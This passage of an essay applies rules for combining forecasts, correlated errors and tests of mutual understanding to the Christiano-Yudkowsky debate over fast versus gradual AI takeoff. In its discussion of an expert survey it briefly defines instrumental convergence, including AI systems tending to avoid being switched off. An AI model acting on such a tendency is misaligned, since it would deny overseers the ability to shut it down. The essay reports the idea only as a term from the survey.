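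Elkin and Wheeler reject this in *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, holding that a combined credence should never fall outside the range of the peers' own credences. They find it absurd that the first doctor should become less worried about a mistake on hearing that the colleague is slightly more worried. But two people who calculate separately will seldom make the same mistake, so their agreement is good evidence that neither has made one. The objection is much stronger if the colleague only read through the first doctor's working and found it convincing.

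The answer also depends on where both people started. At a Californian beach where it is sunny on 80% of days, a friend who gives an 80% chance of sun has told you nothing new. Easwaran and colleagues therefore divide by the odds of the shared starting point:

new odds = first odds × second odds ÷ odds of the shared starting point

If our two forecasters both started with a credence of one third in a fast takeoff, the first has found no evidence either way, and their combined credence is 0.9. If both started at 0.1, each has found evidence for a fast takeoff, and the combined credence is 0.98. If both started at 0.7, it is 0.66. Forecasters rarely say what they would have believed about takeoff before considering any particular argument, but this starting credence can affect the result more than the choice of rule for combining forecasts.

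Another difficulty with multiplying is that the result depends on how people divide up the possibilities. In the earlier example, one forecaster gave 40% to a gradual takeoff by 2045, 20% to a fast one and 40% to neither, while the other gave 5%, 75% and 20%. If we multiply their credences for each of the three outcomes and rescale the products to add up to 100%, a fast takeoff gets 60%. If we consider only whether there will be a fast takeoff by 2045 and multiply the odds, it gets 43%. The average is 47.5% in both cases.

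### When both have read the same arguments

Multiplying the odds can give a badly wrong answer for people who share their evidence. Easwaran and colleagues describe two people who draw a coin from an urn. Some of the coins are fair, and the others land heads two times in three. Each person has a credence of 0.6 in heads. Multiplying their odds gives 0.69, which is higher than the chance of heads for any coin in the urn. Their evidence is about which kind of coin they drew. A credence of 0.6 in heads implies a credence of 0.6 that the coin is biased, so they should multiply the odds that it is biased instead. This gives 0.69 that the coin is biased, and about 0.62 for heads.

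Forecasters who have read the same essays on takeoff are in a similar position, because they disagree about how strongly the arguments support a fast takeoff. Suppose the peers at 0.7 and 0.8 agree that the credence the arguments support is either 0.6 or 0.9. The first must think 0.6 is twice as likely as 0.9 to be correct, and the second must think the reverse. Their odds on 0.9 are therefore 0.5 and 2, which multiply to 1, so they should consider the two values equally likely and have a credence of 0.75 in a fast takeoff. If both had started at 0.8, they should rise to 0.84, and adding more peers could never take them above 0.9.

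In this example, the more careful calculation gives the same answer as the plain average. It also does so for the original pair if the two possible assessments lie equally far outside their credences, at about 0.28 and 0.95. Averaging is also right if exactly one of two people has assessed the evidence correctly and you have no idea which. So 0.617 is easier to defend than 0.818 for forecasters who share their evidence but disagree about an argument.

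The restaurant bill is an exception. The friends share all their evidence there too, but the bill fully determines the answer, and either friend can make a mistake without the other making one. Easwaran and colleagues conclude that multiplying is safe in such a case. But someone who assessed the takeoff arguments perfectly could still be quite unsure what will happen.

The geometric mean of the odds is usually close to the average when both credences are moderate. For 0.7 and 0.8, it gives 0.753, compared with an average of 0.75. But it gives much more influence to people who are nearly certain. If the second forecaster said 0.999 instead of 0.9, the average would rise only from 0.62 to 0.67, while the geometric mean would rise from 0.68 to 0.96. That is appropriate if his confidence is justified, but in a field where people tend to be overconfident, it gives extra influence to the most overconfident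 forecasters.

### Why "equal weight" is hard to state exactly

Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What is the “Equal Weight View”?*, show a defect in averaging, which is that two people can get different answers depending on whether they average before or after new information arrives. We can apply their numbers to two takeoff forecasters who are also estimating whether AI will do most AI research by 2030. The first gives this a probability of 30%, and a fast takeoff a one-third chance if it happens. The second gives it 80%, and a fast takeoff about a 69% chance if it happens.

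Suppose the event happens. If the forecasters wait until then to average, they get about 0.51 for a fast takeoff. If they averaged all their credences beforehand and then update on the event, they get about 0.59. Averaging beforehand gives the second forecaster's view 8/11 of the weight once the event has occurred, because she had thought it much more likely (0.8 against 0.3), while averaging afterwards weights both views equally.

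A Bayesian, who updates by the rules of probability, can't accept that the order makes a difference. Jehle and Fitelson therefore consider a looser version of equal weight, in which peers obey those rules but only have to move close to the average. In this example, "close" has to mean within a little more than six percentage points. An error of that size is tolerable for two people who are 57 points apart, but would be much more serious for peers at 0.7 and 0.8. Jehle and Fitelson also show that peers can't always move equally far and end at exactly the same credence. McCutcheon (2019), in *What the "Equal Weight View" is*, recalls an older proof that people who routinely split the difference are prone to inconsistency over time, but adds that Bayesian updating comes close to splitting the difference in some special situations.

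The other two rules behave differently when new evidence arrives. Suppose both original forecasters make the observation from the first section, which has a likelihood ratio of 3. The table shows the result of combining their credences before or after updating on it.

| Rule | Combine, then update | Update, then combine |
|---|---|---|
| Average the credences | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 0.86 | 0.86 |
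| Multiply the odds | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The main advantage of the geometric mean of the odds is that it gives the same answer whether two people update on a shared observation before or after combining their forecasts. If the observation triples the odds and they multiply their odds after each has updated, they count it twice, and the odds go up by a factor of nine instead of three. Evidence the two have in common therefore has to be removed before multiplying.

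### Keeping the whole range

Elkin and Wheeler think it is a mistake to insist on a single number. In their example, two meteorologists disagree about tomorrow's rain (0.40 and 0.55) and about whether a biased coin will land heads today (0.2 and 0.6), but agree that the coin has nothing to do with the weather. If they average their credences for each combination of weather and coin toss, their credence in rain becomes 0.51 after heads and 0.45 after tails. They would then pay a small fee to see the coin before forecasting the weather. Elkin and Wheeler also construct a set of bets on which the pair can expect to lose money if they keep believing the coin is irrelevant.

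Their alternative is to keep both sets of credences. On takeoff, the forecasters would then have a range from one third to 0.9. In betting terms, each would pay up to about 33 cents for a ticket worth a euro if takeoff is fast, and would sell such a ticket for 90 cents or more. At prices in between, neither would bet, because each has learned from the other that her own price may be wrong. If they then received evidence favoring fast takeoff with a likelihood ratio of 3, the range would become 0.6 to 0.96.

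The range is sometimes enough to make a decision. For the funder in the first section, the threshold for choosing technical work was one half, or one quarter if that work would do three times as much good. A range from one third to 0.9 is entirely above one quarter, so it settles the second case. But it includes values on both sides of one half, so in the first case she needs another way to choose. The range also doesn't show how many people hold each view. If a hundred forecasters agree on 0.8 and one person says 0.01, the range runs from 0.01 to 0.8, though Elkin and Wheeler accept that an outlier may reasonably adopt the majority's view. The range is most useful for reporting a disagreement, alongside a single number for decisions.

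### How much ten forecasters know

Rules that work for two people can give absurd results for a crowd. Suppose ten forecasters each have a credence of 0.8 in a fast takeoff, or odds of 4. If we treat them as independent and multiply their odds, we get about a million to one. We get the same result if 1,010 people are at 0.8 and 1,000 are at 0.2, because the opposing opinions cancel and leave a surplus of ten. This is correct for independent people whose credences can be taken at face value, but it isn't credible for takeoff, where forecasters have learned from one another.

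To see how much shared sources matter, suppose that *n* people estimate the same quantity, that their errors are equally large on average, and that the errors of any two people have a correlation of *r*. A correlation of 0 means that one person's error tells you nothing about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always err together. The average of their estimates is then as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

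*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

For ten people whose errors correlate at 0.6, this is 10 ÷ 6.4, or about 1.6.

| Correlation between errors | Ten people are worth | A thousand people are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nobody has measured the correlation for takeoff forecasts, and 0.6 is only an example. But much of the community that discusses takeoff learned its arguments from a few authors, including Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Christiano. If those authors overlooked something, most of their readers probably overlooked it too. At a correlation of 0.6, adding 990 more readers to the first ten would add about a tenth as much information as one independent forecaster. One equally accurate forecaster who had studied the question separately, perhaps an economic historian who had never read the debates, would add about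 ten times as much as those 990 readers.

We can also use the correlation to correct the multiplication rule. Easwaran and colleagues suggest that if five partly dependent peers provide as much evidence as three independent ones, we should raise each peer's odds to the power of 3/5 before multiplying. They don't give a general way to find the right power. In a simple model, where everyone starts from an even chance and errors in the logarithm of the odds follow a bell curve, the power is 1 ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*). With this power, the ten forecasters at 0.8 justify a credence of about 0.90 instead of near-certainty, and the almost evenly split crowd of 2,010 justifies about 0.503.

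For two people, this model links two of the rules, because with no correlation we multiply the odds, and as the correlation approaches 1 the answer approaches the geometric mean of the odds. At a correlation of 0.6, the pair at one third and 0.9 should arrive at about 0.72, and the pair at 0.7 and 0.8 at about 0.80. Two takeoff forecasters should therefore ask how much of their reading they have in common before they multiply their odds.

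### What people do with advice

Psychologists have studied how people combine opinions. In the usual experiment, participants answer a factual question, such as how many calories an orange contains, then see somebody else's estimate and may revise their own. The experimenters measure how far each person moved and, because they know the true answer, can work out whether moving further would have helped. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) report three studies and call the typical result egocentric discounting, meaning that people give another person's estimate less weight than their own. *Seeking advice* reviews this research and reports that averaging is usually the most successful strategy, but that people combine their estimate with the advice in only some cases.

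According to Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), giving too little weight to other people's opinions reduces accuracy considerably, and the loss grows when several opinions are available, because people give the others about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. Suppose everyone is equally accurate, errors are independent, and you give your own opinion 70% of the weight and other people's 30%. With one adviser, your typical error is about 8% larger than if you had weighted both opinions equally. With eight advisers sharing the same 30%, it is more than twice as large as if you had weighted all nine opinions equally.

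Giving advisers too little weight does less harm when people make the same mistakes. If the errors of all nine people correlate at 0.6, giving the eight advisers a combined weight of only 30% makes your typical error about 11% larger. If the errors were uncorrelated, it would more than double. Underweighting advice therefore hurts a takeoff forecaster's accuracy less than that of someone guessing calories, at least while she listens only to people who have read what she has read.

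People may discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not for anyone else's. This is a weak justification for Christiano and Yudkowsky, who had explained their reasons to each other at length. Discounting may also be a sensible habit outside the laboratory. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* cites 2009 work by Jack Soll and Richard Larrick as showing that participants would do better and earn more if they took more advice, but points out that people who are too trusting in ordinary life can come to serious harm. The right weight also depends on the adviser. *Context of advice* notes that giving an expert only equal weight is already discounting, because the expert is more accurate on average.

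These experiments don't show how takeoff forecasters behave, and none of their questions resembles takeoff. But they do give a forecaster who believes she gives her peers equal weight a reason to check. She can compare her credence before and after each disagreement to see how far she moved.

### Two forecasts from one person

After adjusting for disagreement, a forecaster has two credences. Her independent impression is based on the arguments alone, while her all-things-considered forecast also gives weight to what others believe. For example, she might have an impression of 0.9 and a forecast of 0.7. She should use the forecast to decide what to prepare for. Her impression is more useful to people combining opinions, because it lets them count each person's judgement only once.

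Mixing the two leads to double counting. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, one person has a credence of 0.8 and two others each have 0.6. If all three are independent, multiplying their odds gives 0.9. But suppose the two at 0.6 talk first, multiply their odds, and both arrive at 0.69. If the first person then counts them as two separate opinions, she gets 0.95, the same as if she had met four people at 0.6. The correct answer is still 0.9, because the conversation gave the group no new evidence.

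Averaging doesn't prevent the problem. In a community of ten, one well-known author might have an impression of 0.9 while the other nine have impressions of one third. A survey of impressions would average 0.39. If each of the nine respects the author enough to move halfway towards 0.9, and reports the resulting 0.617, the survey average becomes 0.645. The author's opinion has gone from a tenth of the weight to 55%, although nobody has found a new argument. An onlooker would think that ten people had independently concluded that a fast takeoff was more likely than not, when nine of them had at first concluded the opposite. If the author then reads the survey and becomes more confident because so many people seem to agree, he is partly counting his own opinion as evidence.

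A funder who hears "0.9" may also mistakenly assume that the forecaster has already allowed for her critics, and spend accordingly. So a forecaster should say whether her credence takes other people's views into account, for example: "From the arguments alone I get 0.9. Several people whose judgement I respect are nearer one third, so I would plan on 0.7." If she also says whose views she included, a reader can avoid counting them again.

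It is best to write down the impression before learning what others think, because it is hard to reconstruct afterwards. Someone who runs a survey can ask for impressions first, show the group's answers, and then ask for all-things-considered forecasts. Even then the impressions won't be fully independent, because a forecaster who doesn't count Yudkowsky's belief as evidence may still have learned the argument for it from him. The correction for correlated errors therefore applies to impressions too.

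Colleagues can publish separate forecasts and still work together. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI, gave separate medians for two of its researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. A single median for the group would have hidden the difference between them. But separate forecasts may not be independent, since people who work together may already have moved towards each other's views. A reader who wants to combine the two medians needs to know whether this happened.

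## Testing the charge that one side has not understood the argument

The rules for combining credences assume that both forecasters have judged the same arguments. If one of them misread an argument, his rejection of it is poor evidence against it, and the other has less reason to change her credence. Each side of the takeoff dispute has accused the other of misunderstanding its arguments. The accusation is convenient, because a forecaster who believes it can keep her credence at 0.9 whatever her critics think.

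### The charges on record

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano answered the arguments for a fast takeoff one at a time. One was that understanding arrives suddenly. Christiano wrote that he did not yet understand this argument and was unsure whether it had any merit. He guessed that it depended on everything in the world being connected, so that a mind that understands a little will soon understand nearly everything. Yudkowsky replied that he had instead meant his point about human evolution, that abilities selected for a few simple tasks turned out to be far more general.

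Yudkowsky had similar trouble with a passage about universal AI, meaning AI that could learn to do almost anything given enough time. Christiano thought developers could already build it but didn't bother because it would be very slow. Yudkowsky could not see what this had to do with the speed of takeoff. He wrote that he could not pass Christiano's ideological Turing test, which requires stating a view so well that its holders would take you for one of them. But Christiano had said in the essay that this argument was too complicated to make there, so Yudkowsky had seen only an outline of it.

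Yudkowsky also complained that the essay did not engage with his real view. When he and Christiano talked that evening, he asked whether Christiano's forecast had already come true, since AI could now write simple video games and predict the shapes of proteins. Christiano said it had not, and that he couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky was unable to understand him, wasn't trying, or understood perfectly well and was being annoying for effect. Yudkowsky answered that he knew he had not described Christiano's view, but didn't know what it was or what it predicted. A few minutes earlier, Christiano had said that he didn't understand Yudkowsky's view very well either.

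The charge came up again the following year, when Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, doubted that Yudkowsky could pass an ideological Turing test for the people who disagree with him. Christiano also admitted that he might be misunderstanding Yudkowsky in places, and that he couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky had a more realistic picture of AI development behind his stories of catastrophe.

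Richard Ngo debated Yudkowsky shortly before Christiano did. He found Yudkowsky's central intuitions about intelligence fairly plausible, but not compelling enough to support all the conclusions Yudkowsky drew from them. He thought further debate would probably run into the same obstacle, and suggested it would be more productive for someone to understand Yudkowsky's view from the inside, well enough to rederive its conclusions and find new ways to explain them. By 2022 Ngo had become more critical. He argued that Yudkowsky would have found his ideas easier to spell out if he understood them well enough to justify his confidence.

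### Four different complaints

"You haven't understood the argument" can mean at least four things:

- You have never met the argument.
- You have met it, but you misstate it.
- You state it correctly, but you miss its force.
- You lack an insight that nobody can put into words.

Someone who has never seen an argument lacks evidence that you have, and you can correct that by showing it to him. Until he responds, you can't learn anything about that argument from his forecast, though the forecast may still reflect other things he knows. Yudkowsky was partly in this position with universal AI. Christiano described a similar problem with Yudkowsky's arguments, writing in 2022 that nobody had publicly set out most of them in a form that others could examine. Whoever holds an unpublished argument should trust it less than one that able opponents have tried and failed to refute.

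A misstatement is also easy to check, because the person who made the argument can read the opponent's version and correct it. Christiano misstated the argument about understanding, and Yudkowsky corrected him in one sentence. Outsiders sometimes notice misstatements too. One reader who agreed with almost all of Christiano's 2022 list thought he had misread Yudkowsky on how AI might learn to build molecular machines. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was dismissing the idea that an AI could practise on many small, safe tasks and then combine what it had learned. The reader thought Yudkowsky meant that such an AI would either be too weak for the job or have become generally intelligent, and therefore deadly, along the way.

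Not every misstatement matters. Yudkowsky complained that the essay got the path of economic growth in his scenario wrong. Christiano's main argument still applies if we correct the description, because it is about whether somebody would build and use a slightly worse AI first. Yudkowsky made a more consequential slip when he repeatedly described what Christiano's view "forbids". A fair restatement of a forecast has to include its probability, and Christiano gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one third, so his view didn't forbid it.

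The complaint that someone has missed an argument's force is much harder to assess. In a later comment, Christiano suggested that it comes up so often with Yudkowsky because Yudkowsky believes in strong regularities that hold across nearly all possible futures. If somebody describes a future that breaks one of them, Yudkowsky finds it improbable for that reason, while the other person thinks it is improbable only in the way that every detailed story about the future is. Both could state the regularity in the same words and still disagree about how much it rules out.

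Saying that an opponent hasn't understood your argument often adds nothing to the original disagreement, because "you would agree if you felt the force of my argument" is true of almost any argument. The charge is more useful if you can point to a specific lapse. For instance, an opponent might grant that AI will be able to do all of AI research, but then forecast the pace of that research from the number of human researchers. They have accepted the premise without following it through. If you can't find such a lapse, you should count them as someone who understood the argument and wasn't persuaded.

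### Insight that nobody can put into words

The problem is hardest when the other side has understood the argument and still disagrees, as in Peter van Inwagen's dispute with the philosopher David Lewis about free will. Van Inwagen thinks that we cannot act freely if the past and the laws of nature settle everything we do, and Lewis thought that we can. In *It Is Wrong, Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone, to Believe Anything upon Insufficient Evidence* (1996), van Inwagen admits that Lewis was exceptionally able and had understood all his arguments. His best guess was that he had some philosophical insight that Lewis lacked and that he did not know how to communicate.

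Yudkowsky has made a similar claim about takeoff. At the end of his commentary on Christiano's essay, he wrote that certain generalisations from experience ruled out smooth progress, and that he did not know how to convey them. He had tried to teach the underlying way of thinking and believed he had failed. He expected readers to keep accepting arguments for a gradual takeoff until events contradicted them, and he expected only some to notice even then.

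Experts can have real insights that they can't yet explain. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein describe a good example in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Nurses caring for premature babies could often tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about individual cases and worked out which signs they were responding to. Some of those signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

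The nurses could put their insight into words once someone asked the right questions. Even before then, people could trust it because blood tests kept confirming it. Kahneman and Klein conclude that intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough to learn from and the person has had the chance to do so. Nurses see many babies and soon find out which ones were ill. A takeoff forecaster has seen no takeoffs, so her intuition must come from other things, such as the history of technology or recent AI progress.

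One reader objected to Ngo's criticism, arguing that an expert's confidence should depend on whether her intuitions are correct, not on how easily she can persuade people in words. That is right, but correct and incorrect intuitions can feel the same, so she needs some way to tell them apart. Christiano's list includes two tests. If Yudkowsky's intuitions come from experience, they should help him predict events better than people who don't share them. If they come from having thought through many arguments, he should be able to produce the arguments. Christiano compares the second case to two mathematicians who have different intuitions about a theorem, although both learned from proving similar theorems. They should settle the disagreement by looking for a proof.

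Lewis could have said of van Inwagen what van Inwagen said of him. If people feel they have an incommunicable insight 90% of the time when they are right and 60% of the time when they are wrong, one person's feeling has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of his view. If his opponent has the same feeling about the opposite view, the two cancel, because 1.5 × 1/1.5 = 1. They would not cancel if one person had shown better judgement on related questions that events have since settled, or if only one of them had the feeling. In the second case, an onlooker who started at even odds could move to a probability of about 0.86 that the person with the feeling is right, because on these figures people lack the feeling 40% of the time when they are wrong but only 10% of the time when they are right. The feeling is very weak evidence, though, when it comes from someone who feels sure of his insights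 about everything.

### What a misunderstanding is worth in numbers

In the simplest case, a forecaster has a credence of 0.9 in a fast takeoff based on a single argument. Takeoff will be fast if the argument is sound and gradual if it isn't. She shows the argument to a peer, who rejects it. People like him who understand an argument of this kind reject it 30% of the time if it is sound and 70% if it is unsound. People who misunderstand it reject it half the time in either case, because they are judging something else.

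She starts with a credence of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. If she is certain that he understood the argument, his rejection has a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.7, which lowers her odds to about 3.9 to 1 and her credence to 0.79. If she is certain that he misunderstood it, the ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1 and her credence stays at 0.9.

Usually she won't be certain. If she gave an even chance beforehand that he would misunderstand, then the probability that he rejects the argument is

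- 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.4 if it is sound
- 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6 if it is unsound

The likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.6, her odds fall to 6, and her credence falls to 0.86. All these drops are smaller than the drop under the simplest form of conciliationism. The calculation accepts her original 0.9 without adjustment and treats the peer as a test that gives the right answer only 70% of the time.

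She has to use the chance of misunderstanding she would have given before hearing his verdict. Since she thinks the argument is probably sound, she expects most people who understand it to accept it, so his rejection raises her probability that he misunderstood it from 50% to about 60%. The result of 0.86 already includes this inference, so using 60% in the calculation would count his rejection twice. The inference also depends on her confidence in the argument. An onlooker with no view on whether it is sound would still think there was a 50% chance that he had misunderstood it.

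The charge becomes less useful to her as the number of critics grows. If five peers independently reject the argument, and each had an even chance of misunderstanding it, her credence falls from 0.9 to 0.54. It would fall to 0.12 if all five had certainly understood. To stay near 0.9, she would need to be almost sure that every one of them had misunderstood.

So far she has asked only whether he understood her argument. She may also have misunderstood his argument for a gradual takeoff. To keep the calculation simple, assume that exactly one of the two arguments is sound and that she is as good at judging arguments as he is. Her credence of 0.9 was based partly on her rejection of his argument. If she assumed that she had understood him, that rejection multiplied her odds by 0.7/0.3. Without it, her odds would have been 3.9 and her credence 0.79. The table shows her credence once she has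 allowed for both rejections.

| Chance that he misunderstood her argument | Chance that she misunderstood his | Her credence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0% | 0.86 |
| 0% | 0% | 0.79 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.79 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.79 |
| 0% | 50% | 0.71 |
| 0% | 100% | 0.62 |

If each is equally likely to have misunderstood the other, the rejections offset each other and she ends at 0.79, whether both understood perfectly or neither understood at all. The charge that he misunderstood her therefore supports her credence only to the extent that he is more likely than she is to have misunderstood.

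### How often the charge is right

People tend to think they understand others better than others understand them. Emily Pronin, Justin Kruger and colleagues (2001) named this the illusion of asymmetric insight in *You Don't Know Me, But I Know You*, which reports six studies. Participants thought they knew their friends better than their friends knew them. They also thought that other people's behaviour showed what those people were like, but that their own behaviour showed less about them than their private thoughts and feelings did. In one study, people filled in the missing letters of words. They thought a stranger's answers revealed a good deal about the stranger, but that their own answers revealed little about themselves.

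The last of the six studies is the closest to the takeoff dispute because it compared groups, including liberals and conservatives. Members of each group thought their own side understood the other better than the other side understood them. Both sides can't be right, so this belief is common among people for whom it is false, although the study doesn't show that either side understood the other badly. A forecaster who holds this belief should therefore expect that they would hold it even if it were false.

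*Naive Realism in Everyday Life* (Lee Ross and Andrew Ward, 1996) offers an explanation for why people make this charge. People usually feel that they see the world as it is, so they expect any reasonable person with the same information to agree with them. When someone disagrees, they conclude that he lacks information, is not thinking properly or is biased, and seldom consider that he may have interpreted the same facts differently. Saying that he has misunderstood the argument is one of the milder forms of this conclusion. In related work from 1995, Robert Robinson, Ross and others found that people on opposite sides of disputes such as abortion overestimated how far apart the two sides were.

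Ross and Ward also describe an experiment by Elizabeth Newton that suggests why writers misjudge how clear they have been. She asked people to tap out the rhythm of well-known songs on a table while a listener tried to name them. The tappers expected listeners to succeed about half the time, but the listeners identified only 3 songs out of 120. The tappers could hear the melody in their heads, while the listeners heard only the taps. Similarly, someone who has thought about takeoff for years writes about it with many examples in mind that her reader doesn't see. This is a reason to believe Yudkowsky when he says that people have missed his point, and equally a reason to think that Christiano's critics have missed some of his points.

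These experiments used ordinary people, many of them students, and most of the topics were personal or political. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how familiar they were with ideas from AI safety and how they reacted to arguments about catastrophic risk. The experts fell broadly into two groups, those who saw AI as a tool that people can control and those who saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control. Of the respondents, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. The least worried experts also tended to be the least familiar with AI safety ideas.

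At face value, the survey supports the complaint that many sceptical experts have never encountered the arguments. If a randomly chosen respondent rejected a forecaster's argument that relied on instrumental convergence, the forecaster might put the chance that the respondent had misunderstood it at 79%. With the earlier figures, her credence would then fall only from 0.9 to 0.88.

She should be careful with that figure, though. Some experts may understand the idea without knowing its name, and others may only have heard the name. Familiarity may lead to worry, but people who already find the danger plausible also have more reason to read about it. We can't learn much from Field's survey about AI experts in general, because it covered only 111 people who chose to answer questions about AI risk. It was also about catastrophic risk, and someone can be familiar with every concept in it and still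 expect a gradual takeoff, as Christiano does. Unfamiliarity may explain why a machine learning researcher who has never followed the debate dismisses it, but it can't explain much of the disagreement between people who have argued about takeoff for years.

### Asking the author to accept a paraphrase

Neither side can trust its own impression of who has understood whom, so they need tests. The easiest is for each person to write down the other's argument in new words, including how confident the other is in it, and ask the other whether the description is right. The mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport made it a rule of debate that critics should first restate a position so well that their opponent wishes he had put it that way himself.

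Christiano and Yudkowsky did something like this in 2021, late in their first conversation. Yudkowsky asked whether it was fair to say that Christiano's view ruled out a world-ending AI with no predecessor that contained 90% of the technology and had earned a trillion dollars. Christiano said that he had no strong view about shares of technology and cared instead about what earlier systems could do. If an AI could improve itself explosively in a day, then years earlier there would have been one that could do it in a month, and it would have done so first. Yudkowsky then revised his summary to say that, on Christiano's view, the dangerous AI would have to be a plain example of a technology already earning trillions. Christiano agreed, though he thought that they could make the statement more precise.

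Christiano then summarized what he had learned about Yudkowsky's view. He said Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to come from nowhere with a hugely profitable AI, because regulation and general sluggishness would keep it out of the economy, even if someone could come from nowhere with an AI that ended the world. Yudkowsky accepted this and added, as a second reason, that the world-ending AI would be the first to cross some critical threshold. In less than two hours, each had produced a summary that the other more or less accepted, so at least on these points the misunderstanding could be cleared up.

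Paraphrasing is especially worth trying when an able person's view seems silly to you. In a later discussion of the same debate, several people recommended describing your "mainline", the course of events you mainly expect. Rohin Shah took this to mean picking one possible future and ignoring the rest, which seemed to him such an obviously bad way to reason that he suspected he had misunderstood. Another participant explained that the purpose was to check for contradictions, since your expectations must be compatible if you can describe one complete future that fits them all. Shah agreed that this was useful, though he doubted it was what the others had meant.

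If the peer paraphrases the argument incorrectly, he rejected a different argument, and the forecaster can stay close to 0.9 for now. She should then correct him and ask again. If he still rejects the argument, her credence should fall to about 0.79. If he accepts it, her odds rise by a factor of 0.7/0.3 and her credence reaches 0.95. In either case, she should not count his first rejection.

When an author accepts an opponent's summary of an argument, that is only moderate evidence that the opponent understands it. The author may be too polite to object, or may read the intended meaning into an inaccurate summary. An author may also reject every summary an opponent offers, even accurate ones. It can help to ask someone who shares the author's view, but doesn't know who wrote the summary, whether it is accurate.

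### The blind test

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test in 2011, after Paul Krugman, another economist, claimed that liberals could explain what conservatives think but conservatives could not do the same for liberals. Caplan, a libertarian, offered to join a chat room with five liberal social scientists. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was not really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among libertarians. The name comes from Alan Turing's proposal to test a machine by seeing whether people could tell its conversation from a human's.

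For takeoff, a written version would be easier to organise. Five people who expect a fast takeoff, and one opponent posing as a sixth, answer the same questions about why they expect it. An organiser removes the names and any obvious quirks of style, and a dozen judges who also expect a fast takeoff each try to pick out the opponent. If the judges were guessing, about two of the twelve would pick him, so he passes if two or three do and fails if nine do. The questions should require the candidates to apply the view, for example to a recent AI system that none of them has written about, because anyone can memorise the standard phrases.

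She should use the test result to update the probability that he understood, then adjust her credence accordingly. Suppose people who understand the view pass 80% of the time and people who don't pass 30% of the time. If she began with an even chance that he understood, a pass raises it to 73% and a failure lowers it to 22%. Given that he has rejected her argument, her credence should be 0.83 if he passes and 0.88 if he fails, compared with 0.86 before the test. These changes are small because a single critic's opinion moves her credence by only a few points. The result would matter more if there were many critics, or if she had reason to think this one was much more reliable.

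A good mimic can pass the test without understanding much, and the judges may hold a simplified version of the view. If most people who expect a fast takeoff misunderstand Yudkowsky, as he might well think, someone who understood him perfectly could fail. Christiano's doubt that Yudkowsky could pass is an interesting prediction, but it would mean most if the judges were people Christiano considered good representatives of his side.

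### Naming the premise you reject

Someone can paraphrase an argument accurately without seeing how its parts fit together. The next test is to ask which premise he rejects, and what he would conclude if he accepted it. A person who has followed the argument can usually answer both questions. Someone who names a claim the argument doesn't use has misunderstood the argument.

In 2021 this test revealed a disagreement that the earlier complaints had hidden. After accepting Christiano's summary, Yudkowsky listed what might make the world-ending AI special. It might be the first system that kept improving as developers gave it more computing power, the first to find what he called the real core of generality, or the first whose self-improvement sustained itself. Christiano, who did not believe in such a threshold, said that this was the real disagreement and that he thought all of these models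 were "bonkers". He had understood the claim well enough to reject it directly, so Yudkowsky could no longer explain their disagreement on this point by saying that Christiano had not engaged with his view.

A forecaster can understand an argument and reject it without being able to name the premise he thinks is false. A schoolchild who sees a proof that 1 = 2 can be sure that it contains a mistake before finding the step that divides by zero. A forecaster may likewise think that an argument with six plausible steps is probably wrong somewhere, or that the historical record is strong enough to outweigh it. Either answer is legitimate if he states it and can describe the evidence against the argument. If he can say only that he doesn't find the argument convincing, it is somewhat more likely that he hasn't followed it.

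If he does name a premise he rejects, she should give his rejection the full weight due to someone who understood the argument, and her credence should be about 0.79. She also knows which step to re-examine.

### Predicting the other side's answers

The most demanding test is for each forecaster to predict the other's answers to questions that neither has discussed. Each writes down a credence for, say, ten new questions and a guess at the other's credence for each. They then compare the guesses with the actual answers. A forecaster can't pass by repeating the other's phrases, and nobody has to judge whether a summary was fair. The forecasters can score the test immediately, without waiting to see how the questions resolve.

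Christiano and Yudkowsky tried a little of this without scoring it. Christiano expected Yudkowsky to think that AI would do all of AI research only after the end of the world, and Yudkowsky did. Christiano also thought Yudkowsky should be surprised if, in ten years, AI had become a big deal without anything like general intelligence appearing. Yudkowsky said this would surprise him only mildly, since developers might go a long way in areas where they could collect enormous amounts of data. Christiano was right about the first and partly wrong about the second, which showed that he had taken Yudkowsky's view to rule out more about the near future than it did.

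For *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (2012), Jesse Graham, Brian Nosek and Jonathan Haidt had more than 2,000 Americans fill in a questionnaire about morality, sometimes as themselves and sometimes as they thought a typical liberal or conservative would. People of all political views exaggerated the differences between the two sides, and liberals exaggerated them most. This gives a forecaster reason to suspect that her first guesses about an opponent's credences are too extreme. Many people who know Christiano only as the defender of gradual takeoff would probably guess that he gave a fast takeoff much less than one third.

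To score the test, she needs a baseline for her errors. A simple one is to assume that her opponent will answer every question exactly as she would. If that assumption is off by 30 percentage points on average and her predictions are off by 8, she understands his thinking well. If her predictions are off by 28, she understands little of it, even if he accepted her paraphrase. The questions should be ones on which the two are likely to differ, because where they agree, the baseline will also be accurate and the test won't show whether she understands him.

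### When you are the one who failed

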